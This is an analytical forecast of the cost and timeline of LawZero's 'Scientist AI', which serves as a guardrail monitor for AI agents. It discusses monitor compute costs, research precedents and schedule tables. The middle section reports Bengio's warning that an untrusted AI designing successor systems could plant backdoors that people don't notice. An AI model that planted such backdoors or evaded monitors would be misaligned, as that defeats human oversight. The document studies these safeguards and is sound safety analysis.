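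**Checking outputs.** Wiblin estimated that training a separate monitor as capable as the agent would double the total training cost, and Bengio roughly agreed. The monitor also adds a cost each time it runs. If an agent writes an action of 500 tokens, a guardrail of the same size has to read them, which doubles the computation. In the slower mode, the Explainer might write ten arguments of 500 tokens each for the Predictor to check. Writing and checking them would add 20 times the agent's computation. A company that ran the guardrail on every action and the slower mode on 5% of them would pay about three times as much for computation as it would for the agent alone.

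Bengio's claim holds up well for data conversion at full scale, but the Explainer could make it badly wrong. At six times the ordinary cost, the $4.7 billion project would come to about $28 billion.

### What Bengio expects, and what his critics doubt

In January 2026, Bengio said he was increasingly confident of success within "a reasonable number of years" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He hoped this would come before misaligned systems become powerful enough to do terrible damage.

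In April, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach wouldn't take a decade. He said a small guardrail, or one made by fine-tuning an open model, could come quickly if LawZero found enough engineers, while the version that acts as an agent "might take more years than months". In November, Be Giant reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027. Bengio doesn't seem to have given a date for a frontier-size model trained from scratch.

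His forecast about government money came true within five months, but that says little about his technical forecasts, which nobody can check yet.

No sceptic seems to have published a different date. Sceptics mostly doubt whether the plan will work and whether anyone will pay for it. Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power. Wiblin replied that if this were true, AI companies would already be investing in it. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition leaves the companies little attention for a different approach. He has since published the mathematics, so his first reason no longer applies.

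Wiblin doubted that the companies would have the capacity to respond even to very good results, which is a reason to expect delay. If he is right, a successful small model wouldn't immediately bring in the billions needed for a large one.

### How long earlier methods took

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the closest precedent, because it also changed the training objective but kept the same kind of network. An influential early paper on it appeared in 2017, and the method reached a mass audience five years later, when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Wiblin compared LawZero's planned prototype to GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. GPT-1 was a poor model, but it showed that its method was worth scaling up, and ChatGPT followed four years later.

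Prior-data fitted networks took about as long. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues introduced them in 2021, and by 2025 TabPFN, a network of this kind, was beating the best earlier methods on small tables. GFlowNets also date from 2021. Researchers have applied them to causal graphs, molecules and mathematical reasoning, but five years later they are still mainly a research tool.

Most new methods never spread, so a list of mostly successes makes the process look faster and more reliable than it is. Still, four to five years seems a fair guess for a method that works. Five years from the first Scientist AI paper is early 2030, and five years from the formal design of July 2026 is mid-2031. The later date is the better guide because the 2025 paper didn't contain enough detail for anyone to build the system.

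### How much AI can speed up the work

AI systems now do some of this kind of research themselves. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. In June it reported the best results so far on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up the basic programs that run on graphics chips.

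A computer can calculate a score for each of the three tasks. It can also score candidate training objectives, as long as the search stays in small fictional worlds with a known posterior. A system like Recursive's could try thousands of candidates there. With real text, progress would again depend on slower, indirect tests.

Mathematical gaps may close faster than they would have a few years ago, because AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. A precise conjecture about how the risks of single answers add up might be settled quickly. The limit on dangerous Predictors is harder to give to these systems, because it concerns how real networks make mistakes, and nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to try to prove it.

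The parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up also limit how much time it saves. If AI does half of a two-year project ten times as fast, the project still takes 1.1 years. Training runs, laboratory tests and negotiations with funders would make up much of the other half.

Bengio's own advice further limits how LawZero can use AI agents. He told 80,000 Hours that using an untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI is the most dangerous bet companies are making, because the untrusted AI could plant backdoors that people don't notice. Letting agents experiment in fictional worlds seems harmless enough, but if they wrote the code that trains the final Predictor, LawZero would have to check that code very carefully, which would use up some of the time saved.

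### Catching up with a moving target

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A Scientist AI that started 28 points behind and improved at the same rate would stay two years behind. To catch up within four years, it would have to gain 21 points a year.

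A fine-tuned system can start again from a better open model whenever one appears, so it inherits much of the progress others make. A model trained from scratch, however, starts to fall behind as soon as its training ends. Bengio points out that a Scientist AI can use any new architecture or improvement in memory other researchers find, but that only helps it keep pace.

To catch up with the companies' models, a Scientist AI needs an advantage they lack. Bengio expects its structured reasoning and causal explanations to provide one, since causes such as the laws of physics stay the same when circumstances change. If he is right, the small Scientist AI models should outperform ordinary models trained with the same resources by a margin that widens as the models grow, especially on unfamiliar questions. If they only match the ordinary models, a full-scale version would probably do the same,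 and it would stay behind the companies' models because the companies will have more resources than LawZero.

The index covers many abilities that a research tool doesn't need. A system could trail by 28 points overall and still be the best at choosing between expensive experiments, if its probabilities are good enough in the relevant field.

### A schedule

The durations in this table are assumptions, counted from December 2026. They are based on the gaps in the design and on how long comparable work has taken.

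| Step | When it can start | Assumed duration |
|---|---|---|
| Build and audit the contextualizer | Now | 6 months to 2 years |
| Fine-tune and test a guardrail | Now | 1 to 3 years |
| Find an objective that trains both networks reliably in small worlds | Now | 6 months to 4 years |
| Train small language models and test whether factual syntax keeps its meaning | After the contextualizer and the objective | 6 months to 1 year |
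| Train a model with about 100 billion weights and test its calibration | After the small models succeed | 6 months to 1 year |
| Raise the money for a full-scale model and train it | After the 100-billion-weight model succeeds | 1 to 2 years |
| Prove useful limits on dangerous Predictors and on total risk | Once the objective is fixed | 3 years or more, possibly never |

LawZero can work on the contextualizer, the guardrail and the objective at the same time. It can also prepare the calibration tests before it has a model to run them on. The steps from the objective to the full-scale model must happen in sequence, because few funders would pay billions for a method that had failed at a small size. These steps take between 2.5 and 8 years in total, so a full-scale model without a guarantee would arrive between mid-2029 and the end of 2034. Either extreme would require unusually good or bad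 luck at every step. Middling assumptions (18 months for the objective, nine months each for the small and medium models, and 18 months for the full-scale one) give a total of 4.5 years, or a date of mid-2031. That is close to the five-year precedent, but there are too few precedents to provide much confirmation.

Researchers may never find a way to limit the error in probabilities about hidden intentions, or to prove that training rarely produces a dangerous Predictor. These gaps matter mainly for guarding agents that are more capable than their supervisors, and needn't delay a research tool.

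The dates for the three main uses are therefore quite different:

| Use | Estimated date | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail for ordinary agents | End of 2027 to end of 2029 | A fine-tuned open model, with people handling doubtful cases and no formal guarantee |
| Competitive tool for laboratory science | End of 2028 to end of 2033 | At the early end, fine-tuning is enough; at the late end, the tool needs the new objective and a 100-billion-weight model |
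| Guaranteed system trained from scratch | Mid-2031 at the earliest | The objective takes six months, the proofs three years, and the full-scale run another year |

The guardrail range allows a year for testing with real agents after an early demonstration, or two more years if the first versions block too much. The range for the scientific tool includes a year of laboratory comparisons with research agents, since good forecasts on old data wouldn't show that it can compete. The guaranteed system has no latest date, and it seems more likely than not that no such system will exist in 2036. Its full-scale run comes last because it has to use exactly the training method that the proofs cover.

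The estimated date for a full-scale model depends most on how long the objective takes. Raising that assumption from six months to four years, with the others at their middle values, moves the estimate from mid-2030 to the end of 2033. The assumption about funding and the final run moves it by one year, and those about the small and medium models by six months each. If the Explainer really multiplies the price by six, probably nobody will pay for a full-scale model at all, however well the small ones work.
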